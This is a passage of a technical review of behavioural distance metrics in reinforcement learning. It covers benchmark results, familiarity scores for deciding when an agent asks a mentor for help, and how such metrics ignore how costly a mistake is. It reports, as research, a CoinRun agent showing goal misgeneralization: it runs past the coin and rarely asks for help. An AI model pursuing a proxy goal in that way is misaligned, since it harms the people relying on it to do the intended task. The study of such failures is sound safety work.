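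The correction probably matters more for the reward-based method because, without it, both of that method's terms are noisy. It compares the rewards of randomly drawn actions and the next states those actions lead to. The action-based method compares mean actions, which the agent computes exactly, so only its next-state term is noisy.

The reward-based distance had done far worse than the action-based one in the jumping task, where the rewards don't indicate when to jump. In the walking task, the reward depends on how the body moves, so it helps distinguish states that call for different actions. The background video affects neither the reward nor the best action, so two identical poses in front of different videos should be at distance 0 under either metric. This kind of benchmark is therefore a weak test of which metric transfers better.

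None of the distances helped in a driving test. Bertran and colleagues trained agents to drive along a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, using images from five roof cameras. SAC without a distance scored 168, and the four agents with one scored between 148 and 160. DBC had beaten SAC on this task in its original paper. Bertran and colleagues attribute the change to small adjustments they made to the network. They suggest that the original network suited the task badly and that the distance had compensated for this.

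### Why the scores are so much lower than in 2021

Camera motion explains only some of the difference from the 2021 results. With a still camera, Bertran and colleagues' uncorrected action-based agent averaged 502, compared with 397 when the camera moved. Chen and Pan (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Representations for Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Meta-Learner of Behavioral Similarities*, list the published PSE scores next to those of their own reward-based method, which allows a comparison of all three:

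| Task, still camera | PSEs, 2021 | Action-based agent, 2022 rerun | Adaptive meta-learner, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 500,000 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Ball in cup | 821 | 673 | 944 |
| Pole on a cart | 749 | 348 | 807 |
| Cheetah run | 308 | 305 | 332 |
| Finger spin | 779 | 573 | 933 |
| Reach | 955 | 703 | 980 |
| Walk | 789 | 411 | 893 |
| Average | 734 | 502 | 815 |

The rerun had four times as much training as the original but scored about 230 points lower on average. Their scores matched only on the cheetah task. Bertran and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their algorithm differs from the 2021 method in at least three ways that could lower the score.

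They label their agent "PSE", but the algorithm they describe has no contrastive loss. Instead, it pairs stored states at random and learns a distance between them by minimizing squared error. Replacing the contrastive loss in this way eliminated most of the method's success in the jumping task. The drop could be smaller here, but the change removes half of the original method.

Their agent also compares the actions of a policy it is still learning, whereas Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from a policy they had trained beforehand. A half-trained policy may choose different actions for the same pose when the background video changes. The distance between the two states is then above 0, so training preserves the background information it is supposed to remove.

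Finally, in the rerun, unlike in 2021, the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates their value share one encoder. Chen and Pan tested this choice in their own agent, on the walking task with video backgrounds, and found that sharing the whole encoder worked worse than sharing only its image-processing layers.

Bertran and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these causes. Their results support the idea that comparing actions helps an agent ignore distractions, since even this version of the comparison improved on DrQ. The results are much weaker evidence about PSEs, because the agents did not use the contrastive training that defines PSEs.

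### A reward-based method with higher scores

Chen and Pan's method, the adaptive meta-learner, beat the published PSE scores on all six tasks, by 24 to 154 points. It splits the representation of each screen into two lists of 50 numbers, one for rewards and one for how the state changes. A small network for the first list learns to estimate the difference in reward between two states, and another for the second list learns to estimate the distance between their predicted next states. The agent also learns how much weight to give each list, and it uses DrQ's random crops.

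Here a reward-based method beats an action-based one without needing a policy trained in advance. But Chen and Pan copied the PSE scores from the 2021 paper rather than running PSEs themselves. Their method's average lead of 81 points is much smaller than the gap of about 230 between the 2021 agent and Bertran and colleagues' version of it, so differences in network design and tuning could account for all of the lead.

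Chen and Pan's comparisons within their own code are more reliable. On the running and walking tasks, the agent did worse without the random crops, with a fixed weight between the two lists, or with the sum of absolute differences in place of the learned networks. The last result seems to conflict with Roh and colleagues' finding that a network free to output any distance did much worse than a standard distance on a walking task. Roh and colleagues' agents had a plain background and a single representation, while Chen and Pan used video backgrounds and two representations. Which distance works best seems to depend on the rest of the agent, so a ranking from one codebase may not hold in another.

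Chen and Pan also tested whether an agent's learned features transfer to a different reward. They froze the image-processing layers of an agent that had learned to walk and used them to train new agents to run and to stand. Both learned faster than agents that started from scratch. Features learned from one reward can therefore help with another, at least in the early layers and for the same body.

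### How much of the gain comes from the distance?

Agents like these train on several losses at once, so a higher score doesn't show that the distance caused it. To try to measure the distance's own contribution, Luo and colleagues compared five reward-based methods, including DBC and MICo, with two agents that learn no distance, namely plain SAC and DeepMDP, which learns to predict the next reward and its own next representation. Predicting the next representation is called *self-prediction*. They tested them all on 370 combinations of task and distraction. The distractions included extra random numbers among the inputs, photographs or videos behind the robot, and random noise in every background pixel.

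They also measured how well the encoder filters out distractions, which the score shows only indirectly. For each observation, they computed two average distances in the representation. Pos is the distance to observations of the same underlying state with different distractions, and Neg is the distance to observations picked at random. The *denoising factor* is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

A perfect filter has Pos = 0 and so a DF of 1. If new distractions move the representation by 1 on average and switching to a random observation moves it by 3, the DF is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A DF of 0 means that changing only the distractions moves the representation as far as switching to a random observation.

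Plain SAC and DeepMDP performed well, and DBC, the usual baseline in this literature, did worst. SimSR was the best reward-based method on tasks with numerical inputs. It also uses self-prediction and rescales its representations to a fixed length. When Luo and colleagues added layer normalization (another way of rescaling the numbers inside a network) to DeepMDP, it did about as well as SimSR. On a hard task where a finger turns an object, for example, layer normalization raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926, while SimSR scored 885 without it and 917 with it.

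An encoder trained on both self-prediction and a distance loss generally did not achieve a higher denoising factor than one trained on self-prediction alone.

None of the five methods compares actions, so the study did not test the policy similarity metric or PSEs. It does raise a question about the baselines in earlier work. Agarwal and colleagues compared PSEs with DrQ, which has no self-prediction loss, so we can't tell from their results whether self-prediction would have produced some of the same gain. The agents that Bertran and colleagues trained with a distance also learned to predict their own next representation, but it isn't clear from the paper's description whether the plain DrQ agent did too. If it didn't, part of the gain on the ball and walking tasks may come from the prediction loss.

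A theoretical problem with reward-based distances also applies to action-based ones. Luo and colleagues point out that an on-policy reward-based distance can separate two observations of the same underlying state if the policy reacts to a distraction, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the policy picks one in front of a red background and the other in front of a blue one. The next states then differ, and the later rewards may too. An action-based distance would separate the two observations immediately.

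The finding that the distance adds little is harder to apply to PSEs. All five methods fit distances by regression, and regression and contrastive training gave very different results on the jumping task. Self-prediction also has no direct way to bring a low-floor screen close to its high-floor counterpart, which contrastive training on the policy similarity metric does explicitly. The floor height never changes during a run, so a network can predict it perfectly and keep it in the representation. Self-prediction may therefore be a good substitute when the distraction is unpredictable noise, but a poor one when it is a fixed feature of each environment.

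### Newer tests on the same benchmark

Research on reward-based methods has continued in 2026 without settling this. Roh and colleagues tested their adjustable distance only on reward-based methods.

Instead of fitting distances, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trained an encoder whose output predicts the reward, and predicts its own next value as accurately as the full history of observations would. They tested it on the same six tasks with changing body colours, camera positions and backgrounds, using background videos that the agents had not seen in training. After 500,000 steps, their agent averaged 701, the best of the ten competing methods averaged 599, and DBC averaged 68. None of the ten used an action-based distance.

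Freed and colleagues' analysis of their encoder suggests that the choice between comparing rewards and comparing actions matters less on some tasks. In the reaching task, a two-part arm has to touch a target. If the arm and the target rotate together around the arm's base, the best joint movements stay the same. The researchers looked up the nearest neighbours of several screens in the learned representation and found rotated copies of the same situation among them. The policy similarity metric would put these copies at distance 0, but the encoder learned to group them without comparing any actions. The researchers warn that their encoder keeps only what matters for one reward function, so it has to be retrained when the reward changes.

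### Games and mazes

Other studies of generalization to new levels or layouts have moved away from rewards. *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* (Mazoure, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) argues that reward signals can make an encoder overfit to its training levels. Its method trains the encoder only to recognise similar behaviour in pairs of runs produced by the agent's own policies, while a simple policy on top of the encoder learns from the rewards. Adding the method to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, improved generalization on Procgen, a collection of video games with program-generated levels.

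The idea is close to PSEs, since both link moments in different runs by what the agent does there. But Mazoure and colleagues don't use optimal actions to compute a distance, so they don't need a trained policy or a table of distances beforehand. Their results support learning from similar behaviour without rewards, in a setting much more varied than the jumping task, but don't show whether the policy similarity metric itself would work there.

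Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, use an action-based distance and credit Agarwal and colleagues for the idea. Their agent learns from recorded runs that may be far from optimal, so they compare pairs of a state and a goal. The distance between two pairs is the difference between the recorded actions plus the discounted distance one step later, with the goals unchanged. Walking east towards a goal in one corridor of a maze can therefore match walking east towards another goal elsewhere in it, even if neither run took the shortest route.

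Abbasfar and colleagues use this distance to build a map of the maze in which the same movement points in roughly the same direction everywhere. They then train skills on the map, such as walking in one direction. A simulated four-legged robot that can walk north, south, east and west has all the skills it needs for any maze. They trained the robots on one layout and tested them on others, which came from a random maze generator they added to an existing benchmark. Their method outperformed the leading methods for learning to reach goals from recorded data.

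This removes the need for a good policy in every training environment, which was a major obstacle to using PSEs. But the comparison tests a whole system with several learned parts, so it doesn't show how much the action-based distance contributed. The recorded actions also bring back an old problem. If two runs pass through the same state on the way to the same goal but take different actions, the target distance in training between two identical situations is above 0.

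## Can closeness in the embedding tell an agent that a state is familiar?

Closeness in the embedding can tell an agent that a state is familiar if the network places new states correctly, but the agent has no reliable way to check this. A familiarity score is easy to build. After training PSEs on the jumping task, a program passes every screen from the 18 practice runs through the network and stores each 64-number embedding with the right action. At about fifty screens per run, that is about 900 embeddings. For each new screen, the agent finds the stored embedding with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and uses 1 minus that similarity as the score. It acts alone if the score is below a threshold and asks for help otherwise.

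Cosine similarity suits PSEs because the contrastive loss ignores the length of an embedding. For other embeddings, the choice between cosine and straight-line distance may matter little. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) reports that a nearest-neighbour score did only slightly better with straight-line distance than with cosine on a mobile robot's images from four simulated environments. For vectors of length 1, the two measures always pick the same neighbour, because the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × cosine.

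The threshold has to come from data, since the cosines of PSEs have no fixed scale. One option is to score each practice screen against the other 17 runs and choose a threshold that 95% of the scores stay below. Including the screen's own run would make every screen its own nearest neighbour, with a score of 0. With this threshold, the agent would ask on about 5% of the screens in versions similar to the practice ones.

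The agent can limit its search to stored states that call for the action it proposes, as in the ask-for-help algorithm by Plaut and colleagues. Each practice run contains a single jump, so an agent about to jump compares its screen with only 18 stored screens.

### What the guarantee needs from the distance

The guarantee by Plaut and colleagues rests on local generalization, which formally requires that, for any two states *s* and *s′*,

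|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy, μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in state *s*, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states, and L is a constant. The left side compares how safe two actions would be in *s*, the one the mentor takes there and the one the mentor takes in *s′*. Suppose a driving mentor would brake in *s* and keep going in *s′*. If braking in *s* is safe with probability 0.99 and keeping going in *s* is safe with probability 0.59, the difference is 0.4, so the two states must be at least 0.4/L apart.

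The assumption therefore rules out a distance of zero between two states if taking one state's action in the other would do harm. It allows large distances between states that are alike, but these only lead the agent to ask unnecessary questions.

The true policy similarity metric meets the condition with L = 1, as long as it compares the mentor's own actions and uses total variation. If a mentor who never randomises would act differently in two states, those states are at least 1 apart, and a probability can't change by more than 1. If the mentor would take the same action in both, the left-hand side is 0.

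With this metric, an agent could master the jumping task by asking only four questions. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent always proposes the right action, and it asks for help when no stored screen with that action is within 0.9. In its first game, the block starts 20 steps before its jump, and the agent asks because it has stored nothing yet. It then moves on alone until two steps before the jump, where it asks again because the distance to its one stored screen is 0.9² + 0.9²⁰ = 0.93. It also asks one step before the jump and at the jumping point, where it has no stored screen that calls for a jump. It can then play all 286 versions without help, since every screen is within 0.9 of a stored screen with the same action. If it ever proposed a wrong move, the nearest stored screen for that move would be more than 1 away, and it would ask.

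The proofs by Plaut and colleagues use straight-line distance between lists of numbers and cover much more general settings. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action at every step and limits the number of mistakes. The threshold ε limits the harm from each mistake to L × ε. The expected damage is therefore at most L × ε × the number of mistakes, or 0.1 for ten mistakes with L = 1 and ε = 0.01. If ε shrinks at the right rate as the run gets longer, the bound on total damage and the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor both approach zero. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is reckless.

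The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without this condition, an agent in the worst case must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections, each with its own right action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so an agent that rarely asks must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but over a long run the risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

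If ε shrinks at the right rate, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions with two dimensions and about 900,000 with the 64 dimensions of a PSE. The actual number could be far lower if the embeddings vary in only a few directions. This seems likely in the jumping task, where PSEs mainly represent the distance to the obstacle.

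### The agent doesn't have the true metric

The four-question agent can't exist in practice. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, calculating the distance requires the optimal policy in the new version. An agent that already had this policy would have no reason to ask whether a state is familiar.

The agent could use its own policy instead of the optimal one, but then a repeated mistake, such as always jumping too late on high floors, would put states that call for different actions at distance 0. The low score would let the agent make the mistake without asking.

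*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* proposes a score that an agent can calculate without knowing the optimal policy, because it compares the agent only with itself. The score is the discounted sum of disagreements between the actions in two independent runs of a language-model agent from the same conversation. A language classifier gives each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. A small network learns to predict the score from the conversation so far. If the score is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's probability falls on actions that are equivalent to one another.

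This score measures how consistent the agent is, and it is a poor guide to whether the agent has seen anything similar before or whether its actions are right. The researchers trained agents to lower the score. On one test task, this reduced the agent's average progress over eight runs from 0.375 to 0.125, which fits a drop from three successes to one. The spread between runs also fell, because the agent failed more consistently.

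### How an invariant embedding can hide a hazard

The remaining option is to trust the learned embedding, which only estimates the true distance. It has to extrapolate to new states, and in the narrow grid it did this badly outside the range of the practice versions. Even a very strange screen has a nearest neighbour in the embedding, so having one doesn't show that the screen is familiar.

Training for invariance makes the problem worse because it draws together screens that look different. In the jumping task, the encoder learns to ignore floor height and to group all screens after the jump together. Suppose a new version has a hole in the floor behind the obstacle, something the agent has never seen. Once the block has cleared the obstacle, the encoder may place the screen next to stored screens that call for *right* until the edge. The familiarity score is then low, as it would be for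 a familiar screen, and the block falls into the hole. The true metric would keep the new screen apart from the stored ones, because the optimal policy jumps over the hole.

Invariance training can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving in features it was supposed to remove. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves that an image classifier can count as invariant across its training environments and still use the background. If a new image combines a familiar background with an object from none of the known classes, the classifier can be arbitrarily confident about it, and a detector may then fail to tell the image from the training data. With two classes, a classifier that used only the truly invariant features would give such an image a probability of 0.5, which would be a useful warning. The theorem concerns a classifier's confidence, not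 distances between embeddings, but the same leftover features could place a new state close to stored ones.

In the hole example, the encoder discards information that turns out to matter, whereas the classifier relies on leftover background features that don't. More practice environments should help with the background features, but they would help with the hole only if some of them contained holes.

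Good generalization is also weak evidence that a network can detect unfamiliar states. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image classifiers that share one architecture but were trained differently, some with data augmentation and some with contrastive learning. Across 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, a model's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well the methods worked. We therefore can't tell from the 87.0% that PSEs and augmentation achieved on the wide grid whether the same network would detect a hole.

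### Fewer false alarms

The reason to accept these risks is that an invariant embedding should cause fewer false alarms. If PSEs generalize, they place a robot's pose in front of a new video close to the same pose in front of an old one, so the agent continues without asking for help.

In the linear control problem, the policy similarity distance between two observations depended only on their hidden states. An unfamiliarity score based on that distance would therefore not change with the thousand distracting numbers in the observations, but it would still rise if the hidden state moved outside the training range. If one of those numbers began to matter in a new environment, the score would not reflect that either.

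Work on images provides evidence for this gain. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (2023) ranks a network's features by how stable they are across environments, and finds that this improves novelty detection when the environment changes. In *Do You Know the Way?*, by contrast, the detector built from one environment had to treat the other three as novel, so images of a dark lot counted as unfamiliar to a detector trained on a lit one. This makes sense if darkness affects how the robot should drive, but otherwise each alarm wastes a supervisor's time.

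### An agent that ignored the coin

No published study seems to have tested PSEs as a novelty detector. The narrow grid would be an easy place to do so, because an agent trained with PSEs and augmentation solves about half of its unseen versions. A useful novelty score would be low in the versions the agent solves and high in those it fails.

The most closely related experiments use signals other than closeness in the embedding. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* describes an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and hitting a monster or running out of time gives 0. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, it could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right rather than look for the coin, and it often jumped over the coin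 and kept going. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it later.

The researchers trained a second agent on the test levels as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for one time step. The researchers tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty about its action to determine when it should ask, such as the probability of its most likely action and the entropy of its action probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread). They recorded each measure in the training levels and used its percentiles as thresholds. An agent that asked whenever its top probability fell below the 20th percentile asked on about 20% of steps. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

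The agent did better with help than without it under all five measures, even when it asked very rarely, and the measures worked about equally well. But it mostly asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, which was the real difference from training, so it had usually made its mistake by the time it was uncertain.

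The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats a large distance from the centre as a sign of novelty. On raw images it barely beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It worked better on the agent's internal features, but still no better than asking the expert for help at random, and its requests did not correlate with the misplaced coin. Random asking clearly beat the five uncertainty measures, probably because it spread the expert's help over the whole level.

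To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two networks directly on the test levels to choose between the agent and the expert at each step. Both did much better than every other method. The network that saw the raw image chose the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was on the screen and never when it wasn't. The network that saw only the agent's internal features chose the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to choose the expert near ledges, where the coin often stood in the test levels. The researchers conclude that the agent's features contain no representation of the coin.

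None of these signals compares optimal actions, so the experiment didn't test the policy similarity metric. But a misplaced coin would probably leave a familiarity score based on PSEs unchanged too. In every training level, the coin stands at the end, so its position never changes which action is best, and the metric gives the encoder no reason to represent it. The true metric would reflect the coin's new position, because the optimal policy in a test level heads for the coin, but the agent can't calculate the metric there.

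### Does the finding hold elsewhere?

Uncertainty about actions can work well in other settings. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, used the entropy of an agent's policy to detect situations it hadn't met in training, and found it highly competitive with leading novelty detectors on procedurally generated environments. Simple signals also did well in the larger benchmark by Danesh and colleagues, where measures of the agent's uncertainty significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of 19 environments. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than 3.

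Danesh and colleagues also trained networks on the test environments to decide when to ask for help, as in the CoinRun study. In 15 of the 19 environments, these networks did better when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to do its task apparently doesn't store much usable information about when it needs help. A familiarity score on PSEs would depend on this kind of internal feature.

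Raw observations contain more information, but a detector has to learn which parts matter. It can learn this from labels that mark when help was needed. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares ways of deciding when a robot that follows language instructions should ask for help. A trigger trained on the more detailed of two kinds of labels caught 78% of the moments when help was needed, and 80% of its alarms were correct. A threshold on entropy caught 82%, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. The labels have to come from people or past failures, and a system that will meet new hazards can't have labels for all of them.

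### Rewarding novelty

In exploration, an agent looks for unfamiliar states instead of avoiding them, and researchers have used a behavioural metric to score novelty. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, give an agent a bonus for moving towards states that are far from its usual experience under a reward-based distance, so that a new texture or lighting condition doesn't count as novel.

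Their method doesn't look for the nearest stored state. It averages a batch of recent experience into a single reference point and measures Φ, the distance from the current state to that point. The bonus for a move from *s* to *s′* is

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99, a move from distance 2.0 to distance 2.5 gives a bonus of 0.475, and the move back gives −0.52, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Liang and colleagues prove that the bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal.

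Agents explored simulated mazes with no rewards, over ten runs each. In one square maze, the agent visited 87% of the cells in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best competing method. In a maze with a bottleneck, the two were almost level, at 47% and 46%. The agents received their coordinates directly, so these experiments don't show whether the distance works on images. On robot-arm tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, the full method beat all its competitors, though with only three runs per task.

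These results don't make the distance a good familiarity score. Liang and colleagues warn that using the metric directly as a reward doesn't reliably indicate meaningful novelty, so they measure the change in distance from a reference point. An average is also a poor reference for safety, because the agent may never have visited a state close to the average and may have visited a corner of the maze far from it a hundred times.

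Reward-based distances also have a problem when rewards are rare. If every reward so far has been 0, the distance between any two states is 0, and a familiarity score would rate every state as familiar. Liang and colleagues avoid this by replacing actual rewards with noisy predictions, which keep distances above 0. But the distance added by the noise doesn't reflect any real difference between the states, so a cautious agent couldn't use it to decide where to stop.

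The policy similarity metric ignores rewards, so missing rewards can't make it collapse, but it does collapse when actions don't vary. On a stretch of road where the best action is always to drive straight ahead, every state is at distance 0 from every other, including the states beside a cliff.

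## What is missed when two states call for the same actions but carry different risks?

The metric doesn't account for how much harm a wrong turn of the wheel would do on the road beside the cliff.

### A floor and a ledge

A robot has to walk ten steps in a straight line. In one building it crosses a wide floor, and in another it crosses a narrow ledge. The best action at every step in both buildings is *forward*, so the policy similarity distance between the two starting points is 0.

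The robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and a slip ends the walk. The chance of a slip in ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, in both buildings. If the loss from a slip is 1 on the floor and 1,000 on the ledge, the expected losses are about 0.1 and 96.

The distance is 0 whatever causes the slips. If the surfaces are slippery, the slips are part of the next-state probabilities, which are the same in both buildings. The best transport plan therefore matches "still walking" with "still walking" and "slipped" with "slipped", and the distance between the states in each pair is 0. If the slips are the robot's own errors, the metric leaves them out, because it compares optimal policies and an optimal policy doesn't make those errors.

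The cause of the risk does matter for the on-policy bisimulation metric. If the surfaces are slippery, the expected reward differs by 9.99 at every step, and with γ = 0.9 the metric puts the two starting points about 63 apart. If the robot is clumsy, this metric also gives 0, because the optimal policy it follows earns the same in both buildings. Only the worst-case version, which compares every action, would then separate the two buildings.

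The omission matters most when the robot has to decide whether to ask for help. Suppose the robot is clumsy, and a remote operator who takes over slips on only 0.1% of steps. The operator's expected loss on the ledge is about 10, so handing over control reduces the expected loss by about 86 there and 0.09 on the floor. If the operator's time counts as a loss of 1 per walk, the robot should ask for help on the ledge and walk alone on the floor. But a robot that trained on the floor would get a familiarity score of 0 on the ledge, so it would walk alone there whatever threshold its designers had chosen.

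Contrastive training would also treat the floor and the ledge as a perfect positive pair, so the encoder would tend to discard the image features that show the drop.

### Other risks that leave the distance small

Two situations can also call for the same actions but differ in how often those actions fail. Suppose the last plank holds 99% of the time on one bridge and 80% of the time on another. Stepping forward is the best action on both, and the run ends whether the agent falls or arrives. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the difference in actions between two terminal states (states that end a run) is zero. The distance between falling and arriving is therefore 0, and so is the distance between the bridges.

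This rule did no harm in the jumping task, where every optimal run reaches the right-hand edge and the table contains no crashes. It could do harm if the runs came from a learned policy that sometimes crashes.

If the weak plank is the first of ten, the distance depends on how the program compares a run that has ended with one still going, which the definition leaves open. If a fallen robot counts as still calling for *forward*, the distance is 0. If it counts as calling for no action, it differs from a walking robot at each of the nine remaining steps, and the distance between the bridges is 0.9 × 0.19 × 6.13, or about 1.05. The metric then reflects the weaker plank, but it would still not distinguish a fall from an early arrival.

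A state can also be risky because one wrong action would cause harm. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where a sudden turn could send it into a wall. The optimal policy never makes that turn, so the wall doesn't affect the distance.

Discounting can hide a distant danger. Suppose two corridors are identical for fifty steps, after which a robot must turn aside once in one of them to avoid a stairwell. At the entrance, the policy similarity distance between the corridors is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. It first exceeds a threshold of 0.1 when the stairwell is 21 steps away, which is early enough for a robot that can stop at once but too late for a heavy vehicle that needs thirty steps to brake.

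A person standing at the bottom of the stairs has no reason to count the accident at half a percent of its severity, even if the agent's discounted objective shrinks the harm by the same factor and the metric is therefore consistent with the agent's goal.

The contrastive loss can undo some of the discounting if its scale β is small. Agarwal and colleagues set β to 0.01 in the jumping task. With γ = 0.9, a pair of states whose actions differ once, 44 steps ahead, has a weight of 0.62 as a negative at that setting, compared with 0.01 at β = 1. If the difference is 60 steps ahead, the weight at β = 0.01 falls to 0.16.

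### Why the transfer guarantee doesn't help

The theorem on copied policies limits how much the copied policy disagrees with the optimal one, but not how much value each wrong action loses. Agarwal and colleagues don't derive a limit on lost value from it. The derivation below does, using only one standard result.

That result is the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) states it in a form that suits this case. With discounting, it becomes

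V\*(y) − V^copy(y) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (V\*(yₜ) − Q\*(yₜ, aₜ)) ]

V\*(y) is the value of state *y* under the optimal policy, and V^copy(y) is its value under the copied policy. The state and action at step *t* are yₜ and aₜ when the agent follows the copied policy. Q\*(y, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *y* and acting optimally afterwards. The difference in brackets is therefore the value lost by taking aₜ, which is zero if aₜ is optimal.

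The lemma follows from considering an agent that copies for a while and then switches to the optimal policy. Delaying the switch by one step loses exactly the difference in value between the copied action and the optimal action at that step. These losses add up to the whole gap between copying forever and acting optimally from the start.

Let C be the largest cost of a mistake in any state. If the optimal policy never randomises, the chance that the copying agent takes a wrong action in a given state equals the total variation distance between the two policies there. The average loss at that step is then at most C times this distance. Adding up the steps and applying the theorem gives

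lost value ≤ C · (expected discounted disagreement) ≤ C · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · d

With γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.01, the bound on disagreement is 0.19. The bound on lost value is 0.19 if the worst mistake reduces value by 1, and 190 if it reduces value by 1,000. The tighter factor of 10 would lower these bounds to 0.1 and 100, still a thousandfold difference.

A distance of 0.01 means the first differing action is at least 44 steps away. To keep the bound at 0.19 on the ledge, the distance would have to be 0.00001, which puts the first difference at least 110 steps away. A safe threshold for a familiarity score therefore has to shrink in proportion as C grows, and the metric contains no information about C.

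The constant L in the local generalization assumption plays the same role. It could be 1 for the policy similarity metric only because the payoff there was a probability. If the payoff were measured in units of reward, L would have to be as large as C. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm, which amounts to assuming that C is modest.

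C depends largely on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares small environments that differ only in this respect. The agent errs at a rate ε over T steps and learns from an expert who corrects it in the states it reaches. If it needs *k* steps to recover from an error, its extra loss grows like kTε. If it can never recover, the loss can grow like T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, ignoring constant factors, the extra loss is 0.5 if the agent recovers in five steps and can reach 10 if it never recovers.

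*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) studies a task where mistakes have minor consequences. A model that has written a faulty program can write a correct one on its next turn, so a bad attempt wastes about one turn. A familiarity score that ignored how serious mistakes are would do little damage there.

Using one C for every state also makes the bound very pessimistic, because a single ledge in a building full of wide floors sets C for the whole building. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, prove a bound for imitation learning that avoids this. They multiply the squared error in the agent's action by how much harm a small error can do in that state, then average over the states the expert visits. Their proof assumes that value changes smoothly as the action moves away from the expert's. This is doubtful at the edge of a drop, where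 a slightly larger error can turn a safe step into a fall.

### When ignoring the cost does no harm

If the copied action is the best one, it stays the best however bad a mistake would be. A mentor on the ledge would also choose *forward*. In the derivation, a distance of 0 likewise makes the bound 0 for any C.

This defence of the metric holds only if the match is exact, which the agent can't confirm in a new environment, and the actions are carried out perfectly, which is hard for a robot. Ciftci and colleagues took a simulated robot arm that stacked cubes successfully in 72% of runs and, without changing its policy, added a small random error to every action it chose. Errors of at most 0.005, where actions range from −1 to 1, cut the success rate to 24%. With errors of up to 0.02, the arm never succeeded.

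The metric also reflects a difference in penalties if the difference is large enough to change the best action. Suppose the surfaces are slippery and the robot can refuse to walk for a penalty of 50. With a 9.6% chance of slipping, walking is better as long as the penalty for a slip is below about 523. On the ledge, where that penalty is 1,000, the robot should refuse, so the metric's distance between the ledge and the floor is at least 1. But the penalty for a slip could rise from 1 to 500 without changing the distance. If the slips are the robot's own errors, even a penalty of a million would change nothing, because the optimal policy would walk the ledge without slipping.

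Requiring states to share a value as well as an action wouldn't help a robot that sometimes slips. In the ranking of rules that Abel reviews, an agent can safely merge states that share an optimal action and its value. A floor and a ledge meet this condition because a walker who never slips earns the same on both. Only the stricter rules, which compare the value of every action, keep them separate.

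A second defence is that ignoring the size of rewards lets the metric generalize. For example, the two corridors that give rewards of 1 and 3 per correct action match only because the metric ignores that difference. But the size of the rewards also determines how much the agent loses by making a mistake. A wrong first action ends the run, which loses 1.9 in one corridor and 5.7 in the other, yet the distance between the two starting states is still 0. Ignoring reward differences is harmless if they reflect only how well a job pays or how soon a bonus arrives, but dangerous if they are the agent's only record that something can go badly wrong.

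In the jumping task, the embeddings did separate states by how serious a mistake would be. Agarwal and colleagues note that the group of screens before the jump contains the states where one wrong action leads to failure, and that after the jump the agent's actions no longer affect the outcome. The embeddings separated these states because the agent's action changes at the jump, which happens to be where the danger ends. On the ledge, the danger doesn't coincide with any change of action.

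### How unevenly are the costs spread?

Research on *critical states* suggests that some mistakes have much worse consequences than others, so a single threshold for familiarity may not be enough. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) argues that in many tasks the choice of action matters a great deal in a few states, while in most states the outcome is similar whatever the agent does. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but it has to brake if the car in front brakes hard.

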